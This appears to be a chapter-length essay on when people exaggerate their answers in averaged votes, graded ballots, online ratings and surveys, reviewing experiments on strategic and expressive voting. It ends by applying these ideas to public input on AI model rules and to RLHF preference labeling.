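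Kedar's model predicts that compensational voting should be more common where parties share power and should depend on which other parties are in parliament. The directional theory predicts neither pattern. Compensating also requires some thought about coalitions, so politically sophisticated voters should do it more, whereas the directional theory's supporters expect these voters to rely less on directional voting. In the Netherlands, Kedar found that people with more education and weaker party loyalties were more likely to compensate, which favors the strategic explanation.

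Parties may exaggerate as well. *Relative Extremism and Relative Moderation* points out that left-wing leaders who expect to compromise have reason to present themselves as further left than they are. If they do, a moderate who votes for a party that looks extreme may simply be choosing the one whose real aims match their own.

In *How Diffusion of Power in Parliaments Affects Voter Choice* (2005), Kedar extended the analysis to 14 parliamentary democracies. Kedar's later book, *Voting for Policy, Not Parties*, also covers presidential systems and German federalism. The German evidence doesn't rely on where survey respondents place the parties. Studies that Kedar cites found that the party holding the chancellorship systematically loses seats in later state elections, even after accounting for differences in turnout. Voters may be using state elections to balance the federal government, although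 party loyalties and the economy explain some of the losses.

Compensational voting is the best evidence that people with real political preferences sometimes choose something more extreme than what they want in order to influence a compromise. However, it differs from exaggeration under the mean rule in two ways. First, voters choose among existing parties and don't have to state a false preference, so someone who dislikes lying can comfortably vote this way. Second, one vote has almost no effect on a party's strength in a national election. Kedar's voters consider whether a party is useful, not whether their own vote will make a difference, so even a voter who thinks about coalitions may be supporting a helpful party more than trying to change the result.

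### Ballots that add up grades

Under *evaluative voting*, each voter grades every candidate on a numerical scale and the candidate with the highest total wins. In theory, a strategic voter should use only the top and bottom grades. If a voter's honest grades for the two leading candidates are 4 and 2 out of 5, changing them to 5 and 0 increases the first candidate's advantage from two points to five. Someone voting on a budget under the mean rule can exaggerate so much that the result overshoots the level they want, but this voter can't, because the grades only select a winner.

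*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports a trial of this kind of ballot during the first round of the 2017 French presidential election. More than half of the voters invited at four polling stations agreed to fill in an experimental ballot immediately after voting officially. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, 661 people first marked which of the 11 candidates they approved of. Then 350 of these voters graded the candidates from 0 to 3, and the other 311 graded them from 0 to 5.

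Only 11.7% of the ballots with the shorter scale, and 4.5% of those with the longer one, used nothing but the top and bottom grades. A strategic voter has no reason to distort the grades of candidates who can't win, so a better measure is the share of ballots that gave only extreme grades to the five major candidates, which was 18% with the shorter scale and 8.7% with the longer one. Some of these ballots must have been sincere, since a voter who loves one candidate and hates the other four would fill in the same ballot. But strategic voters who saw the election as a contest between two candidates needed extreme grades only for those two, and these figures omit them if they gave anyone else an intermediate grade.

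Many voters used less influence than they could have. About 35% gave no candidate the top grade on the scale from 0 to 5, compared with about 16% on the scale from 0 to 3. Among people who approved of Emmanuel Macron, the eventual winner, 44% gave him a grade between the two ends of the 0 to 3 scale, and 73% did so on the 0 to 5 scale. These voters seem to have graded candidates the way a school grades students, where even the best has to earn full marks.

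The labels on the scale also affected the grades. In Strasbourg, some voters used grades of 0, 1 and 2 while others used −1, 0 and 1. A strategic voter should treat the two scales alike, since each has a bottom, a middle and a top. Yet all six minor candidates did better on the scale with a negative grade, after researchers added one point to each of its grades to make the scales comparable. Voters who knew little about these candidates were apparently reluctant to give them a −1. This is weaker evidence about how people would grade serious contenders, because an honest grade for someone with no chance of winning does the voter no harm.

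The experimental ballots had no effect on who became president, so voters could not hurt their favorite by voting sincerely. Nobody had campaigned to teach people how to use the new system, either. Baujard and colleagues expect that voters would become more strategic if a country adopted evaluative voting, because parties and the media would discuss how to vote most effectively.

*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier trial, held at five polling stations in 2012, in which 2,340 of the 4,319 people invited took part. The researchers told participants to treat the experimental ballot as they would a real one, rather than asking for their true opinions, in the hope that strategic people would behave strategically. But the ballot still had no real consequences. Conservative voters were also less likely to take part, and researchers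 can correct for politics more easily than for a greater interest in self-expression among volunteers.

Researchers can also look at how the same electorate behaves when its votes count. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, which also uses the 2012 data, attributes part of the difference between the official and experimental results to strategic voting under the official two-round system. In *Not-so-strategic voters*, Baujard and Lebon estimate that less than 7% of the votes in the 2017 election were both strategic and insincere. When voters had to choose between expressing their views and influencing the result, they were twice as likely to give up the influence.

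This suggests that the lack of consequences wasn't the only reason people filled in the experimental ballots sincerely. But the official ballot allowed people to name just one candidate, so voting strategically could mean abandoning their favorite. On a graded ballot, a strategic voter can still give their favorite the top grade and only has to grade a rival unfairly, which many people might find easier.

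### Ratings on websites

Online reviews are probably the averaging system that people use most often. A reviewer who wants to change a product's displayed average as much as possible should give one star or five, and many ratings are at these extremes. Ocean (2023), in *Weighting ratings*, cites research finding that around half of Amazon products have ratings clustered at both ends of the scale.

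This pattern alone is weak evidence that ordinary reviewers exaggerate, since people with mild opinions are less likely to write reviews. Some extreme ratings are also fake. Ocean cites an estimate that about 10% of products on Amazon have manipulated reviews, and another study found signs of fake negative reviews of competing hotels. People with money at stake evidently use extreme ratings to move an average, but they aren't exaggerating opinions they hold about a product they bought.

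A genuine customer's incentive to exaggerate depends on how many people have already rated the product. Suppose a product has four ratings that average 4.5 stars and a fifth customer thinks it deserves three. An honest rating would lower the average to 4.2, while a one-star rating would lower it to 3.8. After 200 ratings, giving one star instead of three lowers the average by only about a hundredth of a star. If customers exaggerate to influence the average, they should do it mostly when a product has few ratings.

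Strategic customers' ratings should also depend on the average they see. A strategic customer who thinks a product deserves three stars should give it one star if the current average is 4.5, but five if it is 2. Honest customers with strong feelings would not switch from one extreme to the other. Ocean mentions evidence of herding, in which earlier ratings bias later ones. If herding pulls ratings toward the average people see, it could hide strategic exaggeration. A better test would ask buyers for a private rating first and then randomly vary the average they see before they post a public one.

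Ocean's own two experiments studied people who read ratings rather than people who write them. Participants judged the quality of ten products or services from summaries of their ratings. Removing the extreme ratings while keeping the average the same did not significantly affect their judgments overall, and neither did flagging suspicious ratings or warning participants about manipulation. People seemed to discount five-star ratings somewhat but take one-star ratings very seriously, so a dishonest one-star review may do more damage than its effect on the average suggests.

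### Why people exaggerate less outside the laboratory

Four of the 74 campus voters admitted to exaggerating. At most 18% of the French ballots gave the major candidates fully strategic grades, and less than 7% of the official votes were strategic and insincere. In the laboratory, about a quarter of beginners' votes were fully strategic, and the share rose to about half with practice. These figures measure different things under different rules, so the exact gap means little. But only a minority of people seem to exaggerate outside the laboratory, at least when they vote once and have little to gain.

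Small stakes can't be the whole explanation, because laboratory participants exaggerated for a few cents. A campus voter who expected eight others to vote, and voted for 100 instead of 70, could have moved more than three euros from one project to the other. However, the laboratory participants kept the money they earned, and they knew that every point closer to their number earned them more. Few students probably cared whether a bicycle workshop got 62 euros or 65. People with real preferences may be almost indifferent among results close to the one they like best, and would then have little reason to exaggerate even if they knew how.

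Some campus voters may not have understood how exaggerating could help them. They received only a short email, without the preparation given to laboratory participants, and they voted once without seeing any results. Office workers who voted on their heating for months were suspected of exaggerating, which fits the idea that practice matters. But these workers also had a personal stake in the temperature, so the comparison can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of having a stake.

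Honesty is another plausible explanation. Misreporting an assigned number isn't lying, but someone who wants the garden to get 40 euros and proposes 100 may feel that they have lied. Others may have wanted the money to reflect what the whole group thought, and some probably voted to show support for a project without thinking much about the formula.

No study has tested these explanations against each other. Puppe and Rollmann varied only the voting rule, and the French researchers varied only the grading scale. In a larger campus vote, researchers could give half the students a worked example of how exaggeration moves the average, to test whether students had failed to see the opportunity. They could also ask some students for "the split you really prefer" and others for "a number to enter in the average". If the second group voted more extremely, the first group's reluctance to lie would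 be the likely reason. Repeating the vote every week with new donations, and announcing each result, would show whether people with real preferences learn to exaggerate as quickly as students with assigned ones.

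## Answers given to express oneself

A student in Karlsruhe who liked the idea of a campus garden could have voted to give it all the money without thinking about how the vote would affect the average. Economists call this *expressive voting*. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, repeat a well-known comparison of such voters to sports fans, who cheer out of loyalty rather than to make the home team win.

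### When saying it is cheap

The economist Gordon Tullock gave the theory its standard example in 1971. Suppose someone likes the feeling of supporting a good cause, but not enough to give $100 to charity when asked directly. Their group then votes on a tax that would take $100 from every member and give it to the charity. Voting yes costs them $100 only if their vote decides the result. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected cost is $1, and someone who gets $2 worth of satisfaction from voting yes will do so. A group could therefore approve a donation that none of its members would have made alone.

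In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed what is now called the low-cost theory of expressive voting. Voters weigh the satisfaction of voting a certain way against the vote's effect on the outcome, and the satisfaction matters more as their chance of deciding the outcome falls. That chance was an estimated 1 in 60 million for the average voter in the 2008 US presidential election. At those odds, if a voter stood to gain $6,000 from one candidate's victory, a vote for that candidate would be worth a hundredth of a cent on average.

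Under the mean rule, every report moves the result a little, so nobody has to be decisive to affect it. In a group of 1,000, a resident who changes their answer by 50 points moves the average by 0.05 points. If they would pay $2 to bring the result one point closer to the one they prefer, the change is worth at most ten cents. In a group of ten, the same change moves the average by five points and could be worth $10.

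The reward for strategic exaggeration shrinks in the same way as the group grows, but the pleasure of making a statement doesn't.

A simple model combines the two motives. Suppose a person dislikes it when the result misses their peak, and also dislikes giving any answer other than the one they would most enjoy giving. If both dislikes grow with the square of the distance, their best report under the mean rule is:

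best report = most enjoyable answer + (w / n) × (peak − result)

Here n is the group size, and w is the weight the person puts on the result relative to the answer itself. The result includes the person's own answer. The table applies the formula to someone with a peak of 60 and a w of 25.

| Most enjoyable answer | Others' average | Best report in a group of 5 | Best report in a group of 1,000 |
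|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the truth) | 50 | 80 | 60.2 |
| 60 (the truth) | 80 | 20 | 59.5 |
| 100 (the party line) | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 (the party line) | 80 | 40 | 99.5 |

The person who likes telling the truth exaggerates a lot in the small group and hardly at all in the large one. When the others in the large group average 80, the party loyalist still reports almost 100, which a purely strategic voter would never do because it pushes the result further from 60. In the group of five, where reporting almost 100 would noticeably change the result, the loyalist drops to 40.

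### More extreme, or only different

The desire to express oneself makes answers more extreme only if people find extreme answers satisfying. A resident who would privately like the city to spend nothing on a homeless shelter may feel better about asking for a modest sum, which moves the answer away from the end of the scale. Party loyalty and anger are more likely to push people toward the ends. People who enjoy being honest will state their true preference.

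Protest votes are the usual example of angry expression. In *The partisan pandemic*, Robbett and Matthews (2020) cite polls taken just after Britain's 2016 referendum, which found that the number of Leave voters who regretted their vote was similar to the margin of victory. If these voters never wanted to leave the European Union, their votes expressed something else. But people can also regret a sincere vote once they see its consequences, so the polls don't show how many votes were expressive.

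People also differ in what feels morally right to them. In *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016) criticize earlier experiments for ignoring this. Someone on the left may feel good about voting for an equal distribution of income, and someone on the right about voting for the distribution that produces the most income overall. If both vote more expressively as their influence shrinks, their votes move further apart, but the average may not change.

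Some people want their answer to be heard, a slightly different motive from enjoying giving it. *Voting as communicating* (2016) models an election in which politicians treat votes as messages about what citizens want. Citizens with extreme views support extreme parties that may have no chance of winning, while citizens with moderate views deliberately abstain. A voluntary consultation that worked this way would collect extreme answers even if every participant was sincere.

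Graham and Huber (2022), in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, let participants choose whether to answer extra questions. They concluded that most respondents get some expressive benefit from answering, especially on subjects with an obvious link to party politics, but that this has more to do with how answering makes them feel than with a wish to be heard. Telling people that nobody will read their individual answers may therefore do little to stop them from expressing themselves.

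### Experiments that change how much a vote counts

The low-cost theory predicts that people will vote more expressively when their vote is less likely to decide the outcome. This is hard to test. In Tullock's comparison between donating alone and voting in a group, the group vote lowers each person's chance of deciding the outcome, but it also spends other people's money and raises more for the charity.

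Carter and Guerette (1992), in *An experimental study of expressive voting*, avoided the problem by having each participant decide alone whether to donate part of $2, knowing that the decision had either a high or a low probability of taking effect. The results weakly supported the theory with one set of parameters but did not support it when the researchers changed them.

In 1996 Alastair Fischer asked a class of 82 students to choose, under several rules, whether 200 Australian dollars would go to a randomly drawn student or to charity. Under one rule the drawn student's choice counted, and under another the majority of the class decided. Because the students chose before the draw, the two rules gave each of them about the same chance of deciding the outcome, 1 in 82 under the first and an estimated 1% under the second. A better comparison is with a rule under which a student's vote could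 not affect what happened to their money. In that comparison, choices differed significantly only among the 20 students who did not make the same choice under every rule.

In *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, Tyran (2004) gave 220 participants about $10 each, had them vote in classroom groups of 10 or 30 on donating it, and asked what they expected others to do. If the proposal passed, everyone donated in one version, and only those who voted yes donated in the other. For someone who is sure the proposal will pass, voting yes makes no difference in the first version and costs about $10 in the second, so the theory predicts more yes votes in the first. The experiment did not support that prediction, but people voted yes more often when they expected others to.

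This bandwagon effect is also expressive if people enjoy being on the winning side. But when a group averages its answers, the effect would make them less extreme by pulling people toward the number they expect from everyone else. Bischoff and Egbert also found a bandwagon effect in 2013, with 418 participants who voted on donations to charity. People were more generous when they thought their vote was unlikely to be decisive, as the low-cost theory predicts, but the study did not measure which effect was stronger.

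The other clearly supportive result in Tyran and Wagner's review comes from *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009). The 104 participants were in groups of 4 to 24. Some members of each group were eligible to vote, for a small fee, for option A, which was fairer and gave the group more money in total, or option B, which gave the voters themselves more. The computer then picked one eligible member at random and carried out that person's choice. By changing how many members were eligible, the researchers varied each one's chance of deciding the outcome from 9% to 100%.

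As that chance fell, the share of votes for the fairer option, A, rose, partly because people who wanted option B stopped paying to vote for it. Votes for B fell faster than votes for A rose, but A still received fewer than half of the votes. In a large consultation, expressive answers could therefore make up a larger share without anyone changing their answer, because people who care only about the result have little reason to take part.

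Wiese and Jong-A-Pin found a similar pattern in an experiment with real majority votes and electorates of different sizes. Participants without clear ideological preferences were more likely to abstain, especially in large electorates. Left-wing participants who voted were at least as loyal to their ideology in large electorates as in small ones, which the researchers count as expressive behavior. Right-wing participants did not show this pattern.

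When a vote hardly matters, people may stop thinking about it, and some will choose the generous option by mistake. Their carelessness can look like expression. In a 2012 experiment by Shayo and Harel with 360 participants, groups of six divided $50 among four of their members. The researchers added an option that hurt the other paid members without helping the voter, and used votes for it to measure how often people chose carelessly.

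Among the paid members, 29% voted for an equal split when they had a 24% chance of deciding, and 40% did when the chance was 0.01%. The difference was only weakly significant, and even 40% is lower than the theory would suggest. With $50 at stake, a one in 10,000 chance of deciding is worth at most half a cent, yet most paid members still didn't vote for equality. The two members of each group with no money at stake chose the equal split between 75% and 100% of the time. Many of the paid members seem to have voted as if their choice would count.

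Kamenica and Egan Brad (2014) found no effect with 459 participants. In groups of nine, people who had received $5, $10 or $15 chose between sharing the money equally and keeping what they had. Some groups used majority voting. Others carried out the choice of one randomly picked member, while the remaining members said what they would have chosen. People supported equal sharing in 49% of choices. Their own financial interest influenced them just as much when their choice couldn't affect the outcome as when it was certain to.

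Of the nine experiments that Tyran and Wagner classify, two clearly support the low-cost theory, three support it weakly and four don't support it. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin classify the evidence differently, counting Carter and Guerette's results and Tyran's as weak support. Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement between results. Picking one person to decide lets researchers control the odds exactly, but that person bears the whole responsibility for the result, whereas voters in an ordinary election share it. *Who Votes Expressively, And Why* adds that results can depend on whether participants make a group decision or an individual one first, because the good feeling from a generous vote can affect what they do next.

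Many people vote against their own financial interest. The researchers agree more on this than on whether people do it more often when their vote counts less. People might also vote generously because they want the generous result, which would not be expressive voting.

In *Partisan bias and expressive voting*, Robbett and Matthews (2018) studied party loyalty rather than generosity. They asked Democrats and Republicans multiple-choice factual questions, such as how much the average global temperature had changed. Some participants earned a bonus if their own answer was right. Others voted in small groups and earned the bonus if most of their group was right. Voters gave more partisan answers than people who answered alone, and were much less likely to get a question right when the correct answer was unfavorable to their party.

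This is good evidence that sharing a decision can make answers more partisan, but it doesn't prove that voters deliberately gave answers they thought were wrong, because they also had less reason to think hard. Partisan gaps shrank when the researchers offered corrective information for free, but voters generally declined it when they had to pay.

Robbett and Matthews did not find this gap between voters and individuals when they asked more than 600 Americans about COVID-19 in spring 2020. One question compared tests per person in the United States and Italy, where the rate was then much higher. Among people voting in groups of nine, 34.2% of Republicans and 14.2% of Democrats said that the United States had done at least as many tests per person. Among people paid for their own answers, 33.7% of Republicans and 12.6% of Democrats said so. Republicans and Democrats seem to have held different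 beliefs about the pandemic, whereas in the earlier study much of the difference between them disappeared when people answered for themselves.

None of these experiments used averaging. In a majority vote, a person has a small chance of changing the whole result, while under the mean rule they are certain to change it slightly. The expected effect can be the same, but people may treat the two situations differently.

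### Cheering in surveys

One answer to an opinion poll has even less influence than one vote, so if the theory is right, expressive answers should be very common in surveys. Political scientists call this *expressive responding*, and they have mostly looked for it in questions about facts, because they can pay people for correct answers.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that such payments shrink the gap between Democrats and Republicans. But people who don't know the answer still have little reason to stop giving the one that favors their party. With five options and a prize of one dollar, a blind guess is worth 20 cents whichever option they pick. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore also paid people for admitting they didn't know. According to the study's abstract, quoted in the blog post *The Myth of the Rational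 Voter*, this made partisan gaps about 80% smaller than they were without payment.

The 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of the gap was insincere. Someone who half believes that unemployment rose under the other party's president may stop saying so when offered payment, even if they never knew the true figure. Reichman University's *Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes four experiments in the United States and Israel on whether people can tell factual statements from opinions. Reducing the urge to express a political view made answers less partisan but no more accurate.

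Later studies have generally found smaller effects. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarizes a 2026 review by the political scientist Matthew Graham, who reanalyzed data from 44 American studies. When researchers did nothing to discourage expressive answers, Democrats and Republicans differed by an average of 19% of the response scale. Payments for correct answers, requests for honesty and other methods reduced this difference to about 14%. Payments, the most common method, reduced partisan bias by about a third. Some of these methods may be too weak to remove all expressive answers, so the true share of bias due to such answers could be higher.

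Graham also distinguishes two reasons payment might work. Suppose a Republican has seen signs that the economy is doing well under a Democratic president, but says in a survey that it is doing badly. They may be misreporting on purpose to help their side. Or the president's name may remind them of everything they dislike about the government, so that they sincerely conclude the economy is bad. Payment could make them honest in the first case and more careful in the second, and researchers would see the same change in their answers either way.

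Some people clearly misreport what they believe. Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose the obviously smaller Trump crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. But if most expressive answers came from a wish to support one's party, the strongest partisans should give the most. In Graham's review, attempts to discourage expressive answers reduced the partisan difference by 21% among strong partisans, 27% among weak partisans and 17% among people who only leaned toward a party, showing no clear trend with strength of partisanship.

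Other researchers think that people mostly believe what they tell surveys. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers about political rumors, including the false claim that Obama is a Muslim, and found little sign that people had endorsed the rumors insincerely. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, reviewed the research and concluded that evidence of insincere answers on divisive political matters is limited.

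Graham reached a similar conclusion about views of the economy after Trump's return to office. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that he asked more than 2,800 American adults to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation. The government had not yet published the figures, so nobody could look them up. Offering a $2 bonus for a correct prediction did not make the answers less partisan.

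These studies suggest that the wish to express oneself makes political answers somewhat more extreme, but that most of the difference between the parties would remain without it. The findings may apply less to questions unrelated to party politics. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding*, which uses daily Gallup polls, found that people's answers about their own finances were less politicized than their answers about the country. An organizer who wants fewer expressive answers could ask residents how long they waited for a bus instead of whether the city runs its buses well.

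Researchers may also get more honest answers by first asking the question that respondents seem to want to answer, which is one of the methods that Graham reviewed. For example, someone who has already said that they disapprove of the president may answer more honestly about the economy. The evidence for this method is mixed, and it probably works only if the extra question matches what people want to express.

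### When respondents think their answers count

Researchers can't pay people for correct answers about their own preferences, because nobody else knows what those preferences are. But they can give people a reason to take the question seriously by using the answers to decide something. This is why Carson and Groves emphasize whether respondents see a survey as consequential.

If a park would cost a household $80 and is worth $50 to it, a purely self-interested person should vote no in a yes-or-no survey, even if the survey has only a 1% chance of deciding whether the park is built. The reason to vote no disappears only when that chance is zero, so on this account the important difference is between having no influence and having some.

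If people get satisfaction from expressing a view, their answers can also depend on how likely those answers are to decide the outcome. Suppose voting for parks gives this person $1 worth of satisfaction, but the park would leave them $30 worse off. They should vote yes if their answer has less than about a 3% chance of deciding the matter, and no otherwise. A survey with a very small chance of affecting policy could then produce the same answers as one with no chance at all.

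The field experiment by Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau fits this second account better. They compared decisions that committed people to a payment with decisions that had no direct financial consequences. Their results suggest that people can answer truthfully without a binding commitment if they think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. However, people who believe that officials listen to surveys may differ from skeptics in other ways, such as how much they care about the issue.

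Researchers also disagree about how answers are distorted when a survey has no consequences. In *Are Hypothetical Referenda Incentive Compatible?* (1997), Cummings, Elliott and colleagues found that people were more willing to support a contribution in a hypothetical vote than in a real one. Haab, Huang and Whitehead replied in 1999 that the hypothetical answers might only have been more random. If most people would really vote no, random answers raise the share of yes votes even if nobody is trying to look generous. Kamenica and Egan Brad's participants, however, made much the same choices whether or not the choices were hypothetical.

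Real consequences do more to encourage sincere answers to a yes-or-no question than to one that asks for a number that will be averaged. Telling people that their answers count gives them a reason to read the question carefully and to avoid expressive answers they would regret. But when the answers are averaged, it also tells people that they can shift the result by exaggerating.

In the earlier model, both can happen in the same group. Suppose one of five people has a peak of 60 and at first thinks there is only a 10% chance that the council will adopt the average. If the council then promises to adopt it, the expected effect of any answer becomes ten times as large, which raises w from 2.5 to 25.

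| Most enjoyable answer | Others' average | Report with a 10% chance of adoption | Report after the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the truth) | 50 | 64 | 80 |
| 100 (the party line) | 80 | 89 | 40 |

The promise makes the honest person exaggerate much more. It stops the party loyalist from cheering, but the loyalist then answers below 60 to offset everyone else's high answers. Neither gets closer to reporting their true peak. The spread of answers might rise, fall or stay the same after the promise, depending on how many people of each kind are in the group.

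In a group of 1,000, the same promise would change either person's report by less than half a point. This assumes that people know how little influence they have, but most of the Karlsruhe students who voted under the mean rule overestimated theirs. A council that tells thousands of residents that every answer matters may encourage the same mistake, and some residents could exaggerate as much as they would in a group of five.

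Using the median instead of the average would remove the strategic reason to exaggerate, but most people could still overstate their wishes without changing the result. A promise to use the answers would therefore discourage expressive answers only among people who think they might be the middle voter.

An experiment could separate the two motives by randomly telling some groups that the council is very likely to adopt their result and others that it is very unlikely to. Within each condition, half would use the mean and half the median. If people mainly exaggerate for strategic reasons, a higher chance of adoption should make answers more extreme under the mean but not under the median. If they mainly want to express support for their side, a higher chance of adoption should make answers less extreme under the mean, with a weaker effect under the median.

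## Surveys, online votes and ratings used to shape AI behaviour

When AI companies consult the public on how their models should behave, participants have less reason to think about how to move the average answer than residents whose council has promised to adopt it. The companies have kept the final decision for themselves and have combined the answers in ways that few participants could have guessed.

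### Votes on rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked Americans to help "pick rules for our AI Chatbot" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). They wanted a *constitution*, a list of principles that an AI model learns to follow during training.

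*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an online vote on how an AI should behave. The 1,002 participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but the organizers included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organizers supplied 21 statements to start with, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the organizers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive entries, 275 statements remained.

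The organizers told participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and that the researchers wanted it to behave in line with the public's values. Huang and colleagues do not report explaining how votes would become rules. Software first placed participants on a map according to how similarly they voted and then divided them into groups with k-means, a common method for finding clusters. This produced two groups. Each statement then got a score called *group-aware consensus*:

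score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.72. The organizers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cutoff at 0.723, so this statement would have just missed it.

An "agree" vote counts the same from someone who loves a statement as from someone who mildly approves of it, so nobody can exaggerate their support for a single statement. But there were only 95 places, so a participant who mildly supported one statement and strongly supported another could have voted against the first to improve the second's chances. They would have needed to know about the limit and guess which statements were close to the cutoff.

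The formula also gives people in a smaller group more influence. Suppose the groups have 700 and 300 members and everyone votes on the statement above. One more "agree" from the larger group raises the statement's score by about 0.001, while one from the smaller group raises it by 0.003. People could vote on other statements strategically to get into the smaller group, but few seem likely to try.

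They also had little to disagree about. Huang and colleagues measured how divided the votes on each statement were and found that the typical statement was about as divisive as one that 87.5% of people support and 12.5% oppose.

The result did not bind Anthropic. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2023), the company trained a new model on the public's principles, but the Claude model it offered to customers used a constitution Anthropic had written. The two constitutions shared about half of their values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the later version of Anthropic's document, lists members of Anthropic's staff, several Claude models and many other contributors as authors.

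### Rankings and ratings of responses

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked people to judge a chatbot's responses instead of general principles. It included about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, rated some criteria for a good response and wrote criteria of their own.

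An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers then proposed changes to the Model Spec (in another version of the process, an AI model did this), rather than using a formula to turn participants' answers into rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the changes, deferred others and set the rest aside.

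This resembles Kawamura's local authority, which consults residents and decides the details later. A participant who wanted to influence the Model Spec could still have exaggerated, but would have had to guess how the researchers would read their answers and what the reviewers would accept.

The ratings did later go into a formula. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used them to build a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. One criterion for a question about universal basic income was that the response should cite real trials. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), with a larger number meaning that they cared more. A response earns points for each criterion it meets:

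points = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion

Hitzig and colleagues then divide the response's total by the highest total it could have earned. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but a criterion with sixteen raters counts only twice as much as a criterion with one.

This matters because participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so each participant-written criterion had only one rater. If 16 people give a shared criterion an average of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as a participant's own criterion rated 10. Raising a rating from 4 to 10 adds 6 points to a participant's own criterion but only 0.75 points to a shared one, because the rating is averaged with 15 others. Exaggerating could therefore have the most effect on the criteria participants had written themselves, which they probably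 cared about most.

Even for shared criteria, one person's rating counted for far more than it would in a survey that averaged all 1,000 participants' answers to one question, because only about 17 people on average worked on each prompt.

Hitzig and colleagues do not report telling participants about the formula, and they present the scores as a way to diagnose how models behave, not as targets for training. Participants therefore had little reason to exaggerate. To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, most of them from the original survey, to rank new responses. The response with the higher score won a little over 60% of the comparisons. This shows the ratings contain real information, but it can't rule out exaggeration, because someone who rates a criterion 10 when they mean 4 still gets the direction of their preference right.

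OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was still investing in this kind of public feedback. Anthropic (2026) ran a much larger survey, which asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Curing diseases such as cancer was among the top three hopes of 48% of respondents, and 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI. The survey covered attitudes to AI in general rather than rules for a particular model, so respondents had no specific decision to influence.

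Another recent project avoids averaging within a community. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), each community first discussed how it wanted AI-generated images to represent it. One designated leader then rated the images on the community's behalf. A single rater has no other raters to outweigh and so no reason to exaggerate, unless someone later averages the ratings of several communities. However, a member who expects the leader to look for a compromise could still exaggerate during the discussion.

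### What each answer format lets people overstate

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people how readily its chatbot should give political opinions, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Of these people, 300 prefer 7 and 700 prefer 4. If the 300 all report 10 instead, the mean rises from 4.9 to 5.8, while the median stays at 4.

| What people report | Mean | Median | Share above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 4.9 | 4 | 30% |
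| All of the 300 report 10 | 5.8 | 4 | 30% |
| A quarter of the 300 report 10 | 5.1 | 4 | 30% |
| A quarter of the 300 report 10 and a quarter of the 700 report 0 | 4.4 | 4 | 30% |

In the laboratory, roughly a quarter of beginners' votes are fully strategic. If the same share of people on each side exaggerate, the mean ends up lower than if everyone had answered honestly, because the people who want a lower number are more numerous and have more room to exaggerate. The mean rises to 5.8 only if the 700 stay honest. If they expected the others to report 10, they could bring the mean back to 4 by reporting an average of about 1.4.

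The last column shows what would happen if the company instead asked only whether the number should be above 5. The 300 could only answer yes or no, and answering no would not help them. As with Kawamura's yes-or-no questions, the drawback is that the company could not tell whether they wanted 6 or 10.

Numerical ratings also raise a problem unrelated to strategy. Dietrich and List point out that an average is meaningful only if the scale isn't arbitrary. Temperatures can be averaged, because averaging in Celsius and converting to Fahrenheit gives the same result as converting first. Ratings of how much someone cares probably can't be, since one person's 5 may be another's 8. The median requires only that people agree on which answers are higher.

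AI developers often ask people, called labelers, which of two responses is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), software uses many of these comparisons to estimate a score for any possible response, and the model learns to give responses that score highly.

Labelers who choose between pairs of responses can exaggerate a preference only over many choices, by picking the kind they prefer more often than they honestly would. In the standard statistical model, if a labeler picks one kind of response with probability p, the estimated difference in score is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A labeler who slightly prefers cautious responses might honestly pick the cautious one 60% of the time, because the bolder one is sometimes better written. The estimated difference is then 0.41. If the same labeler picks the cautious response 95% of the time, the estimate rises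 to 2.94, the same as for someone who cares about caution about seven times as much.

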